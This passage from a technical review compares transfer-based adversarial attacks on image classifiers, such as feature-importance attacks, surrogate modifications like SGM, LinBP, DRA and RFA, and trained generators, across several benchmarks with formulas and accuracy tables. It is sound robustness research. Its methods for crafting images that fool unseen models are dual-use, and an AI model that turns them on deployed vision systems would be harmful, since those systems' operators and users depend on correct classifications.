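The weighted sum starts at 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.4. Lowering feature 1 by one unit reduces the sum by 0.6, compared with 0.1 for feature 2. Feature 3 counts against the correct class, so FIA raises it. Feature 2 would have had the largest weight if FIA had used only the first masked copy, but its gradient changes sign when different pixels are hidden, so the values mostly cancel in the average. FIA's premise is that features that still have large weights after averaging belong to the object and matter to other models too.

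The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA, 2022) also weights features by importance, but it averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. If the path is straight and starts from black, this averaging is close to the scaling transformation (SI), as it was for TAIG.

### The same attacks on two back-ends

Li and colleagues added these methods first to I-FGSM and then to their strong back-end. The table gives average victim accuracy over ten surrogates, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

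| Method added | I-FGSM back-end | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

On I-FGSM, methods that use some information about the useful direction did much better than those that only disrupt features. TAP improved the attack by a third of a point, NRDM left the average unchanged at 91.58%, and FDA weakened the attack, raising the average to 94.72%. ILA lowered the average to 82.10%, and ILA++ did slightly better.

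On the strong back-end, NAA went from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 0.2, effectively a tie, and FIA went from a gain of 11.5 points to a loss of nearly 12. ILA++ still helped, but by less than one point. Badly chosen layers probably don't explain these results, since Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings for each surrogate.

The formula for FIA suggests why a stronger base might remove its advantage. Let $J_l(x_k)$ contain the derivatives of the layer's features with respect to the pixels. An ordinary attack on the class score and FIA then use these pixel gradients:

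$$\text{ordinary: } J_l(x_k)^{\top} g(x_k) \qquad\qquad \text{FIA: } J_l(x_k)^{\top} w$$

The ordinary attack recomputes $g$, the gradient of the score with respect to the features, at every iteration. FIA uses the same $w$ throughout, so it effectively replaces the upper part of the surrogate with one averaged gradient. On I-FGSM, this averaging reduces overfitting. The strong back-end already reduces overfitting with its random transformations, and FIA's weights, computed from the original image, become less accurate as the image changes. But NAA's weights are also fixed, and NAA ties with the baseline, so fixed weights can't fully explain why FIA does much worse.

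### The averages hide large differences between surrogates

NAA still helps with some surrogates. The next table compares the strong back-end with and without NAA, first on the nine victims that Li and colleagues also used for tuning and then on the 15 new ones.

| Surrogate | Nine victims, without NAA | Nine victims, with NAA | 15 new victims, without NAA | 15 new victims, with NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
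| MLP-Mixer | 46.60% | 41.28% | 67.43% | 63.04% |
| Inception-v3 | 58.62% | 54.66% | 69.70% | 67.18% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 32.04% | 42.48% | 41.89% |
| VGG-19 | 48.33% | 49.58% | 57.09% | 57.44% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 54.42% | 55.51% | 57.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 38.04% | 52.38% | 53.93% |

NAA strengthened the attack with the first three surrogates and weakened it with the other three, on both sets of victims. Because the pattern held on the new victims, which weren't used for tuning, it probably reflects a real difference between surrogates. NAA's biggest gain was with MLP-Mixer, at 5.3 points on the original victims and 4.4 on the new ones. But MLP-Mixer is a poor surrogate. On both sets of victims, the strong back-end did worse with MLP-Mixer and NAA than with ConvNeXt-B and no NAA.

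TAP's results vary even more with the surrogate. With ConvNeXt-B, TAP lowered the original victims' accuracy from 33.64% to 27.26%, a larger gain than NAA's. With ResNet-50, which most other benchmarks rely on, it raised accuracy from 35.70% to 63.34%. Testing on ResNet-50 alone would therefore make TAP look useless on a strong back-end.

### New victims, a larger budget and a different cap

Li and colleagues repeated the strong back-end test on the 15 new victims and, separately, with the more common budget of 16/255.

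| Method added to the strong back-end | 15 new victims, 8/255 | Original victims, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.65% | 22.73% |
| TAP | 62.13% | 25.85% |
| NRDM | 67.64% | 31.55% |
| FDA | 80.91% | 57.16% |
| ILA | 52.65% | 17.69% |
| ILA++ | 52.96% | 18.54% |
| FIA | 62.92% | 36.55% |
| NAA | 53.48% | 22.93% |

The small gain from ILA++ disappeared on the new victims, mostly because of one surrogate, the vision transformer Swin-B. With Swin-B, ILA++ weakened the attack, raising the victims' accuracy by 18 points. Over the other nine surrogates, the victims' accuracy averages 51.4% with ILA++ and 53.1% with the back-end alone. An attacker can avoid using ILA++ with Swin-B, so the overall average understates the method's practical value.

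At 16/255, ILA lowered the average by five points and ILA++ by four. ILA nearly halved the victims' accuracy with DeiT-B, another vision transformer, from 20.68% to 11.18%, but made no difference with ResNet-50. Li and colleagues don't discuss why the larger budget helps ILA. It may help because ILA extends an existing change and needs room to do so.

NAA improved on the baseline with seven of the ten surrogates at this budget, but its average was 0.2 points worse because it lost 12 points with the vision transformer BEiT-B and seven with Swin-B.

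ILA's gain at 16/255 under the per-pixel cap disappears when the cap is on the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation, but the conclusions about FIA and NAA stay the same. On I-FGSM, NAA and FIA still led, lowering the victims' average accuracy from 92.61% to 82.00% and 85.33% respectively. The strong back-end alone lowered it to 55.46% in this test. Accuracy was higher when the back-end was combined with ILA (59.67%), ILA++ (60.64%) or FIA (64.12%), and above 72% with each of the three plain disruption methods. NAA again roughly tied with the back-end alone, averaging 56.5% against 56.0% over the same six surrogates as in the earlier table, except that ViT-B replaced MLP-Mixer.

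### FIA and NAA lead when each method runs alone

TransferAttackEval runs each feature attack without other components. The table gives the attack success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The Activation Attack (AA, 2019) uses only a plain feature distance.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (plain iterative baseline) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
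| AA | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| TAP | 77.0% | 77.6% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| ILA | 94.5% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| NAA | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |

FIA and NAA lead on all four victims, which supports the original claim that importance weights help. The FIA paper reported gains over earlier attacks of 9.5% against normally trained models and 12.8% against defended ones. FIA trails DI, the best input transformation in the equal-copies test, by one or two points on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but leads it by 19 points on Inception-v3 and 25 on ViT. FIA needs about 80 gradient evaluations per image (30 for the weights and one for each of 50 iterations), while DI with five copies needs 250.

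Zhao and colleagues conclude that AA is weaker than PGD because it ignores the cross-entropy loss. AA is clearly worse on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but it ties on Inception-v3 and is five points better on ViT. FIA doesn't use the cross-entropy loss either, so leaving it out can't be the main problem. FIA's weights do contain information about the correct class, which a plain distance like AA's lacks. AA was also designed for targeted attacks, where it moves the features in a specific direction, towards those of an image from the target class.

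The choice of layer matters for every attack that uses only one. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle block of ResNet-50 always worked best and that the last block did much worse than the earlier ones. The last block's features are probably too specific to the surrogate, while the earliest layers mainly respond to colours and textures.

This ranking is consistent with TA-Bench, which also found large gains for FIA and NAA on I-FGSM. Replacing a weak attack with FIA works well, but adding FIA to a strong attack is usually a mistake.

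### Why FIA and NAA do so poorly in 2026

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that FIA and NAA barely beat momentum. (They also count IR and TAIG, discussed earlier, in this family.)

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| FIA | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| ILPD | 63.3% | 59.6% |
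| P2FA | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Some of the published averages don't match the individual scores. For instance, FIA's 13 scores average 41.0%, but the published average is 38.6%. The right-hand column shows averages calculated from the individual scores. By these averages, FIA is about three points ahead of momentum and NAA is about four points ahead.

Against Inception-v3, FIA's success rate is 48 points lower in the 2026 benchmark than in TransferAttackEval (40.2% versus 88.4%), and NAA's is 47 points lower, while momentum's is only 18 points lower. General differences such as the images and input sizes should affect momentum too, so something about the 2026 set-up seems to hurt FIA and NAA in particular.

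FIA and NAA may have trailed in the 2026 results because the attacks stopped after ten iterations, when feature attacks in TransferAttackEval were still improving. Their settings may also have weakened them. Even with full access to ResNet-50, NAA fooled it on only 84.7% of images, compared with 99.9% for momentum. No one has varied the iterations and settings separately, so the 2026 scores are weak evidence that FIA and NAA trail by as much as the table suggests.

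The way an attack computes its weights also matters. The random patch attack (RPA) keeps FIA's basic design but computes the weights by hiding patches of various sizes, and it averages 59.5%. DANAA, which replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one, reaches 56.6%.

### How ILPD, BFA and P2FA differ from FIA

**ILPD** (intermediate-level perturbation decay) keeps the ordinary loss but weakens the perturbation inside the network. At a chosen layer, it mixes the adversarial image's features with the original's before passing them on:

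$$z = f_l(x) + \gamma\,\big(f_l(x') - f_l(x)\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

If a feature has risen from 2 to 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the next layer receives 2.2. The upper layers therefore receive features close to those of the original image, and their gradients still indicate how to attack the features that support the correct class. Like FIA, ILPD takes these gradients near the original features, but it recomputes them at every iteration.

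**BFA**, proposed by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, computes feature weights on the intermediate images of an I-FGSM attack instead of on masked copies of the original. This is meant to give less weight to features that matter mainly to the surrogate and more to features that hidden models are likely to use. I-FGSM is suitable because it overfits to the surrogate. Partway through the attack, it has already damaged the features that the surrogate relies on most, so the gradients there can bring out other evidence for the correct class. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat features that support the correct class differently from those that count against it.

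In *Pixel2Feature Attack* (**P2FA**), Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing feature attacks take many steps in pixel space but are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space. With fixed weights, as in the FIA formula above, every iteration pushes the features in the same direction $w$. P2FA instead perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixel values that produce the perturbed features. This last step has to be approximate because there may be no image within the perturbation budget that has exactly those features.

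When the surrogate is excluded, BFA beats momentum by 36 points and P2FA beats it by 34, so differences in how the averages were computed can't explain their lead. Extra computation might explain some of it. BFA needs gradients from a preliminary attack and P2FA converts features back into pixels, but the 2026 tables don't report how many gradients either method uses. Even so, BFA scores about the same as the block-based transformation SIA (71.1%) and well below OPS (91.2%), which keeps the ordinary loss.

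Neither BFA nor P2FA has undergone the test that erased NAA's average gain. TA-Bench appeared in 2023, before both, and Wang and colleagues didn't combine attacks from different families. Testing BFA this way would require choosing whether its weights come from I-FGSM, as now, or from the strong back-end's own intermediate images. Those images should overfit the surrogate less, so they might be less useful for telling the two kinds of feature apart. For P2FA, the choice is whether to apply the random transformations while perturbing the features, while recovering the pixels, or both.

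## Did modifying or retraining the surrogate model keep its advantage?

An attacker can also change the surrogate, either by altering how gradients flow back through it or by retraining its weights. The skip gradient method (SGM), which alters the gradients, strengthened TA-Bench's strong back-end with every surrogate it applies to, and no feature attack did that. Results for retraining conflict. On ResNet-50, two of the four retraining methods in TA-Bench beat everything else on a simple back-end but fell behind the strong baseline. Yet one of them, DRA, scored highest of any surrogate modification in the 2026 benchmark.

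### Changing only the backward pass

ResNets and transformers consist of residual blocks. Each block computes a change $F_i$ to its input and adds it to that input:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + F_i(z_i)$$

The route that carries $z_i$ forward unchanged is called a skip connection. During backpropagation, the gradient is multiplied by the derivative of every block in turn. SGM scales down the part that comes from $F_i$ by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

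$$\text{ordinary: } 1 + F_i'(z_i) \qquad\qquad \text{SGM: } 1 + \gamma F_i'(z_i)$$

Take two blocks with derivatives $F_1' = 2$ and $F_2' = 3$. The ordinary gradient is (1 + 2)(1 + 3) = 12. (In a real network the 1 is an identity matrix.) Half of this gradient (2 × 3 = 6) comes from the route through both $F_1$ and $F_2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the gradient falls to (1 + 1)(1 + 1.5) = 5, and the route through both blocks' derivatives contributes only 1.5, or 30%. The share from the route that uses only skip connections rises from 8% to 20%. The smaller total doesn't affect an attack that uses only signs, but the new proportions can change the sign of a pixel's gradient.

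LinBP, or linear backpropagation, changes how gradients pass through ReLU, the function that sets negative values inside a network to zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever ReLU has produced a zero, while LinBP lets it through unchanged. Suppose a pixel feeds two units with values −2 and 3, and the gradients arriving at them are −0.8 and 0.5. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the first gradient and gives 0.5, so the attack raises the pixel. LinBP adds both and gives −0.3, so the attack lowers the pixel. ConBP is a compromise that uses the derivative of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In its basic form, it lets through 12% of the first gradient and 95% of the second, for a total of 0.38.

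Two other methods apply mainly to vision transformers. The output of an attention layer is $AV$, where $V$ holds the contents of the image patches and $A$ sets how much each patch draws on the others. A small change to the image affects both:

$$d(AV) = A\,dV + (dA)\,V$$

PNA ("pay no attention") drops the second term, treating the attention weights as constants. SE ("self-ensemble") attaches a classifier after every transformer block and attacks all of these classifiers, so one network serves as several surrogates.

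### When a strong back-end reveals a gain

The table shows average victim accuracy in TA-Bench at a budget of 8/255, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Surrogate and method | I-FGSM alone | I-FGSM with the method | Strong back-end alone | Strong back-end with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGM | 87.79% | 72.56% | 35.70% | 31.97% |
| EfficientNetV2-M, SGM | 95.46% | 79.64% | 52.98% | 27.82% |
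| Swin-B, SGM | 94.81% | 90.55% | 45.24% | 24.27% |
| DeiT-B, PNA | 90.28% | 87.14% | 36.58% | 19.76% |
| DeiT-B, SE | 90.28% | 89.18% | 36.58% | 18.61% |
| ViT-B, SE | 90.28% | 90.15% | 32.74% | 35.93% |
| ConvNeXt-B, LinBP | 88.32% | 89.05% | 33.64% | 18.81% |
| EfficientNetV2-M, LinBP | 95.46% | 96.96% | 52.98% | 90.10% |

Several of these methods gained more on the strong back-end than on I-FGSM, the opposite of what happened with FIA and NAA. With DeiT-B, SE lowered accuracy by only one point on I-FGSM but by 18 points on the strong back-end. With ConvNeXt-B, LinBP made I-FGSM slightly worse but improved the strong back-end by 15 points. Testing on a weak base attack can therefore understate a component's value as well as overstate it. Perhaps I-FGSM overfits these surrogates so badly that better gradients make little difference until random transformations reduce the overfitting.

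SGM is the most dependable of the group. When Li and colleagues switched to 15 new victim models, it improved the strong back-end by 2 to 17 points with all eight surrogates that have skip connections. It also did so at a budget of 16/255 and under a cap on the perturbation's total size. However, SGM had an advantage over PNA and SE because its decay factor was tuned for each surrogate, while they kept their original settings.

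SE's results depend on how the surrogate was trained. SE weakened the attack with ViT-B but gave the best score in the whole comparison when the surrogate was DeiT-B, which has the same architecture. The pattern was the same on the new victims, except that at 16/255 SE also helped with ViT-B, lowering accuracy from 13.16% to 11.38%. PNA strengthened the attack with all four transformer surrogates on the original victims. On the new victims, it lost two points with ViT-B but kept its gains with the other three.

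LinBP is riskier. With ConvNeXt-B, it cut the new victims' accuracy to 30.81%, the lowest figure for any method and surrogate in that test. But averaged over the ten surrogates, it raised their accuracy from 52.65% to 64.06%, because the attack nearly stopped working with EfficientNetV2-M and MLP-Mixer, even though Li and colleagues had tuned the layer where LinBP starts. With ResNet-50, LinBP's 11-point gain on I-FGSM became a loss of 0.6 points on the strong back-end, and ConBP's 13-point gain shrank to 0.7. Testing either method only with ResNet-50 and I-FGSM would have overstated how much it helps a strong attack and missed the improvement with ConvNeXt.

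The other benchmarks differ on whether LinBP or SGM is better with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found LinBP ahead on all four undefended victims, by 27 points on Inception-v3. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found the two about level overall, at 46.6% and 46.5%. In their results, LinBP led by 14.5 points on VGG-16 and SGM led by 11 on the transformer PiT, so the choice of victims accounts for part of the difference between the benchmarks.

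TransferAttackEval also reports inconsistent figures for SGM. Its success rate against DenseNet-121 is 79.1% in the main results, slightly below the plain PGD baseline, but 90.3% in a separate analysis. Zhao and colleagues also changed the forward pass for that analysis, which might explain the gap, but LinBP had the same change and scores 98.1% in both sets of results. At 8/255, SGM beats PGD on DenseNet-121 by 69.8% to 53.9%. The 79.1% figure is probably not reliable evidence that SGM fails.

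### Four ways to retrain a surrogate

**RFA**, the robust feature-guided attack, takes its surrogate from adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within a training budget $\rho$, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Such a model must rely on features that small changes can't easily disturb. An attack that succeeds against it must distort those features, and other models probably use them too. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), the paper behind RFA, recommends a surrogate that is only slightly robust, and the size of $\rho$ matters a great deal.

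**DRA**, the distribution-relevant attack, fine-tunes an ordinary classifier so that its gradients follow the data. It minimizes roughly this:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)-\nabla_x\log p(x\,|\,y)\big\|^2$$

The first term keeps the model accurate. In the second, $p(x\,|\,y)$ is the true distribution of images in class $y$, which nobody knows exactly, so training has to estimate its gradient. If the two gradients match, lowering the surrogate's confidence in "dog" also moves the image away from what dogs look like, which should change other models' predictions too.

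**LGV** ("large geometric vicinity") and **MoreBayesian** produce many surrogates instead of one. LGV continues training with a high learning rate and saves the models it passes through. MoreBayesian, which TA-Bench's own authors developed, fine-tunes once to obtain a probability distribution $q$ over weights and then draws models from it. In TA-Bench, both attacks use one model per iteration:

$$g_k = \nabla_x L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x_k),y\big), \qquad \theta_k \sim q$$

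For LGV, $q$ means a random choice from the saved models. After training, neither attack needs more gradient evaluations than an attack on a fixed surrogate, so averaging more gradients can't explain any gain.

### The reversal on ResNet-50

Li and colleagues tested the retraining methods only on ResNet-50, using models that the original researchers had released. The table again gives average victim accuracy. (A dash marks a figure left out of this comparison.)

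| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM, 8/255 | Strong back-end, 8/255 | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Strong back-end, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.79% | 35.70% | 76.99% | 15.30% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 15.18% | 9.67% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 13.43% | 14.66% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 52.81% | 10.93% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 30.89% | – |

At 8/255, RFA and DRA rank first and second with I-FGSM but fourth and last with the strong back-end, behind an unmodified ResNet-50. LGV and MoreBayesian, which gained less with I-FGSM, improve the strong back-end by about 4 and 9 points. SGM, which needs no training, gains almost exactly as much as LGV.

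The back-end lowers victim accuracy by 52 points with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, by 4.5 with RFA and not at all with DRA. Random resizing, one of the back-end's components, may partly explain this, since Jiang and Chen found that it reduced transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate. Li and colleagues also chose the whole combination by testing it on ordinary models, so they might have chosen a different one if they had used RFA or DRA as the surrogate. The reversal shows that these two surrogates combine badly with this back-end, but they could still combine well with another.

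The gains from LGV and MoreBayesian may survive because these methods vary the surrogate's weights, which the back-end does not change. Random variation alone doesn't seem to be enough. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rated DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian among the most effective ways of changing the surrogate. GhostNet, which varies a model through random dropout and altered skip connections without fine-tuning, did clearly worse.

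### DRA and IAA lead elsewhere

Wang and colleagues added most surrogate modifications to a ten-iteration momentum attack on ResNet-50. The next table includes two recent methods, adversarial weight tuning (AWT) and backward propagation attack (BPA). It also includes the dark surrogate model (DSM), a network trained from scratch on another network's class probabilities.

| Attack | What it changes | Published average, 13 models | Average without ResNet-50 |
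|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | Fine-tunes the weights to follow the data | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| AWT | Adjusts the weights during the attack | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| BPA | Smooths the gradients of ReLU and max-pooling | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| DSM | Trains a new surrogate | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| IAA | Smooths ReLU and rescales the residual blocks | 48.1% | 43.7% |
| LinBP | Ignores ReLU in the backward pass | 46.6% | 42.1% |
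| SGM | Weakens the gradient through residual blocks | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| Momentum | Nothing | 38.3% | 33.1% |

The older methods still beat momentum by about nine points with the same number of gradients. BPA scores another 22 points above LinBP by using smooth derivatives in place of a linear one, so changing the backward pass can help more than LinBP had shown. But no one has tried BPA on TA-Bench's strong back-end, where LinBP's gain with ResNet-50 disappeared. ANA, a newer method that uses masks and a small extra network to focus the surrogate on important regions, averages 38.2%, practically the same as momentum.

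Wang and colleagues compared transformer methods using ViT as the surrogate. A combined version of PNA and patch dropping averaged 53.6%, and SE with its refinement module averaged 54.6%. LL2S, a newer method that exploits redundancy in the network, reached 75.6%. The comparison has no plain momentum attack on ViT as a baseline, so it ranks these methods but doesn't show how much each one adds.

DRA's lead is larger against defended models. Its success rate averages 82.3% over the five defences, compared with 60.5% for AWT and 31.5% for momentum. On the seven undefended models, DRA leads AWT by only seven percentage points. Against randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote, DRA reaches 85.7% and AWT 44.9%.

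TransferAttackEval doesn't include DRA. In that evaluation, Zhao and colleagues name the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) as the best surrogate modification. IAA replaces ReLU with softplus and scales each residual block by its own factor, so it resembles ConBP and SGM combined. A search tunes these settings to align the surrogate's gradients with the data distribution, which is also DRA's aim. The table gives attack success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

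| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| SGM | 79.1% | 83.0% | 55.4% | 31.8% |
| LinBP | 98.1% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 40.0% |
| DSM | 95.7% | 90.8% | 57.3% | 27.3% |
| IAA | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.9% | 50.2% |
| RFA, slightly robust surrogate | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| RFA, strongly robust surrogate | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% |

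IAA leads only on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where several attacks have success rates close to 100%. On the two harder victim models, both versions of RFA come close to IAA or beat it, and on ViT they beat it by 13 and 23 points.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that surrogates that transfer better are worse in other respects. Their argument rests mostly on IAA, whose modified ResNet-50 classifies only 34.9% of the test images correctly but produces the adversarial images that transfer best to DenseNet-121. However, SGM and LinBP leave accuracy at 100% and still transfer better than the original surrogate. DSM also transfers better than the original, and it scores better on both of the study's measures of interpretability. An attacker therefore doesn't need an accurate surrogate, but making one less accurate isn't a way to improve transfer.

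### Two surrogates called RFA

TransferAttackEval's two accounts of RFA seem to contradict each other. In the discussion, Zhao and colleagues write that RFA performs relatively poorly, sometimes below the PGD baseline, because robust models represent images differently from the ordinary victim models. But in their comparison of surrogate properties, RFA has a success rate of 99.1% on DenseNet-121, second only to IAA.

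The two accounts fit different surrogates. The 99.1% came from a model trained with a budget of $\rho = 0.1$ on the total (Euclidean) size of the change. This budget is tiny, since changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 gives a total size of about 12 when colours run from 0 to 1. The poor results came from a model trained to resist any change of up to 8/255 per colour value. Even this model falls below PGD only on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, and on ViT it has the highest success rate of any iterative attack in TransferAttackEval.

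The strongly robust surrogate also does best against robust victims. It fools one adversarially trained model on 62.0% of images, compared with 24.8% for the slightly robust surrogate and 22.1% for PGD. The two lower figures are close to that model's error rate without any attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute RFA's failures to robust and ordinary models using different features. This explanation also fits RFA's successes here, since the attack would damage the features that robust models use.

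### Which differences between the benchmarks matter?

The number of iterations can't explain why DRA leads in Wang and colleagues' 2026 evaluation, which ran ten, but trails in Li and colleagues' TA-Bench, which ran 100. DRA also comes first after 100 iterations when the back-end is I-FGSM and the budget is 16/255. The number of iterations may matter more for IAA. It beats DSM on all four victims in TransferAttackEval, which runs both attacks for 50 iterations without momentum. In the 2026 evaluation, which uses ten iterations with momentum, IAA loses to DSM by 13 points. Since both settings changed, the results don't show which of them hurt IAA.

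The choice of victim models affects how large DRA's lead is more than whether it has one. Without the five defended models, DRA still has the highest average in the 2026 table. In TA-Bench, RFA and DRA still did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 when tested on 15 new undefended victims. With the strong back-end at 8/255, the victims' accuracy was 52.38% with the ordinary ResNet-50, 62.08% with RFA, 68.80% with DRA and 47.13% with MoreBayesian, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

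The ranking of surrogates changes when the victims are adversarially trained. Three such victims kept an average accuracy of 94.17% under the strong back-end with an ordinary ResNet-50. LGV and MoreBayesian lowered this by only about one point, while DRA lowered it to 88.32% and RFA to 86.37%. Li and colleagues attribute RFA's success to the training method it shares with these victims, and Zheng and colleagues also observed better transfer between models trained in the same way. RFA and DRA are therefore better choices against a victim expected to be robust, even at 8/255, where both seem poor choices against ordinary models.

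Whether RFA and DRA help or hurt on the strong back-end depends on the **perturbation budget**. Doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 turned RFA's loss of 7.3 points into a gain of 5.6, and DRA's loss of 15.4 points into a gain of 0.6. RFA also did better than LGV at the larger budget. Li and colleagues describe the results at 16/255 as consistent with those at 8/255, except that a different method leads on I-FGSM, but much of the reversal seen at 8/255 disappears for RFA and DRA.

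A robust surrogate should need a larger attack budget, because it was trained to resist small changes. TransferAttackEval shows how much this depends on $\rho$. When Zhao and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, the strongly robust surrogate's success rate on ViT fell from 73.3% to 17.6%. The slightly robust one fell only from 63.1% to 41.6%, and at that budget it had the highest success rate of all the attacks on both ViT and Inception-v3. Zheng and colleagues also report that DRA and IAA need a larger budget to work well, and suggest this is because the two methods make semantically meaningful changes to the image instead of adding irregular noise.

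The back-end accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two benchmarks. In the 2026 benchmark, which uses a simple momentum attack with a budget of 16/255, DRA's average success rate on the seven undefended victims is 88.2%. The closest setting in TA-Bench is I-FGSM at 16/255, where DRA leaves an accuracy of 13.43%, a success rate of 86.6%. The victims and images differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the benchmarks clearly don't conflict about how strong DRA is with a simple attack.

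They differ because TA-Bench also includes the strong back-end. At 16/255, DRA with I-FGSM (13.43%) is slightly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 with the strong back-end (15.30%), and combining DRA with that back-end (14.66%) is no better than DRA alone. An attacker can therefore get about the same result by retraining in DRA's way or by transforming the input. Transforming the input is easier to apply to a new architecture because it needs no training, but an attacker who can download a finished DRA model doesn't need to train one either.

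RFA benefits from the strong back-end at 16/255, as do LGV and MoreBayesian at 8/255. But every retraining result in TA-Bench starts from ResNet-50, which isn't the best surrogate available. MoreBayesian's 27.09% is much worse than the 18.81% that LinBP reached with ConvNeXt-B or the 18.61% that SE reached with DeiT-B, both without retraining. Li and colleagues left retraining newer architectures to future work, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning ConvNeXt or DeiT in the same way would improve those results.

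## Did trained generators and groups of surrogates beat simple baselines?

An attacker can also train a network to produce adversarial images, or craft each image using several surrogates at once. Both approaches beat the most basic attacks. But the best generator in TA-Bench did clearly worse than the strong back-end, which needs no training. Elaborate ways of weighting a group of surrogates have rarely beaten a plain average.

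### How a generator learns to attack

A generator $G$ takes a photograph and outputs an altered one. During training, the surrogate $f$ stays fixed and only the generator's weights $\theta$ change:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}(G_\theta(x))),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each training photograph, the generator produces an altered version, clipping brings it within the budget, and the surrogate classifies the result. Backpropagation computes gradients through the surrogate to the pixels, as in I-FGSM, and then continues to the generator's weights. Updating those weights changes how the generator alters every later image.

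A trained generator attacks each image in one pass, but this saves computation only for an attacker with many images. Training it for one pass through ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images takes 1.28 million gradient evaluations on the surrogate, plus the passes through the generator. TA-Bench's strong back-end uses 100 gradients per image, so it could attack 12,800 images with the same number of gradient evaluations.

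Generators differ mainly in their training loss. The Cross-Domain Attack (CDA, 2019) applies cross-entropy to the change in class scores instead of the scores themselves. If an alteration moves "dog" from 10 to 4 and "cat" from 2 to 6, the loss uses −6 and +4. Images the surrogate classified with high confidence therefore count for more. A CDA generator trained on paintings or cartoons can still attack photographs.

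GAPF (2021) ignores the class scores and maximizes the distance between the original's features and the altered image's at one layer:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_l(\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}(G_\theta(x)))-f_l(x)\big\|^2$$

The 2026 benchmark lists GAPF as LTP and CDA as CDTP. GAPF's loss is much the same plain feature distance that NRDM uses. NRDM showed no gain over I-FGSM, but GAPF is the best untargeted generator in both benchmarks. This may be because an iterative attack can increase the distance by exploiting quirks of a single image, while a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of images.

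### GAPF against the strong back-end

Li and colleagues trained the generators against ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and ran the strong back-end on the same network with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the victims' accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The older convolutional networks are ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, and the newer ones are EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B. The last column also includes MLP-Mixer.

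| Attack | Three older convolutional networks | Two newer ones | Four transformers | All ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 55.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 80.21% |
| TTP | 45.1% | 90.8% | 94.3% | 77.92% |
| CDA | 41.3% | 75.3% | 86.1% | 69.96% |
| BIA | 26.3% | 81.2% | 91.0% | 68.24% |
| GAPF | 9.3% | 53.5% | 81.2% | 52.91% |
| Strong back-end | 6.8% | 30.8% | 45.8% | 31.14% |

GAPF nearly matches the back-end on the older convolutional networks and slightly beats it on VGG-19 (6.20% against 7.14%), but it trails by 35 points on the transformers. Tests on only ResNets, VGG networks and Inception models would have shown the two attacks to be nearly equal.

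Some of the weaker generators were designed for other tasks. TTP and C-GSP are targeted attacks, and BIA was designed for victims trained on different data from the surrogate. Both optional modules proposed in BIA's paper made it weaker here, raising the victims' accuracy to 71.65% and 72.69%, though the modules might still help on other kinds of images.

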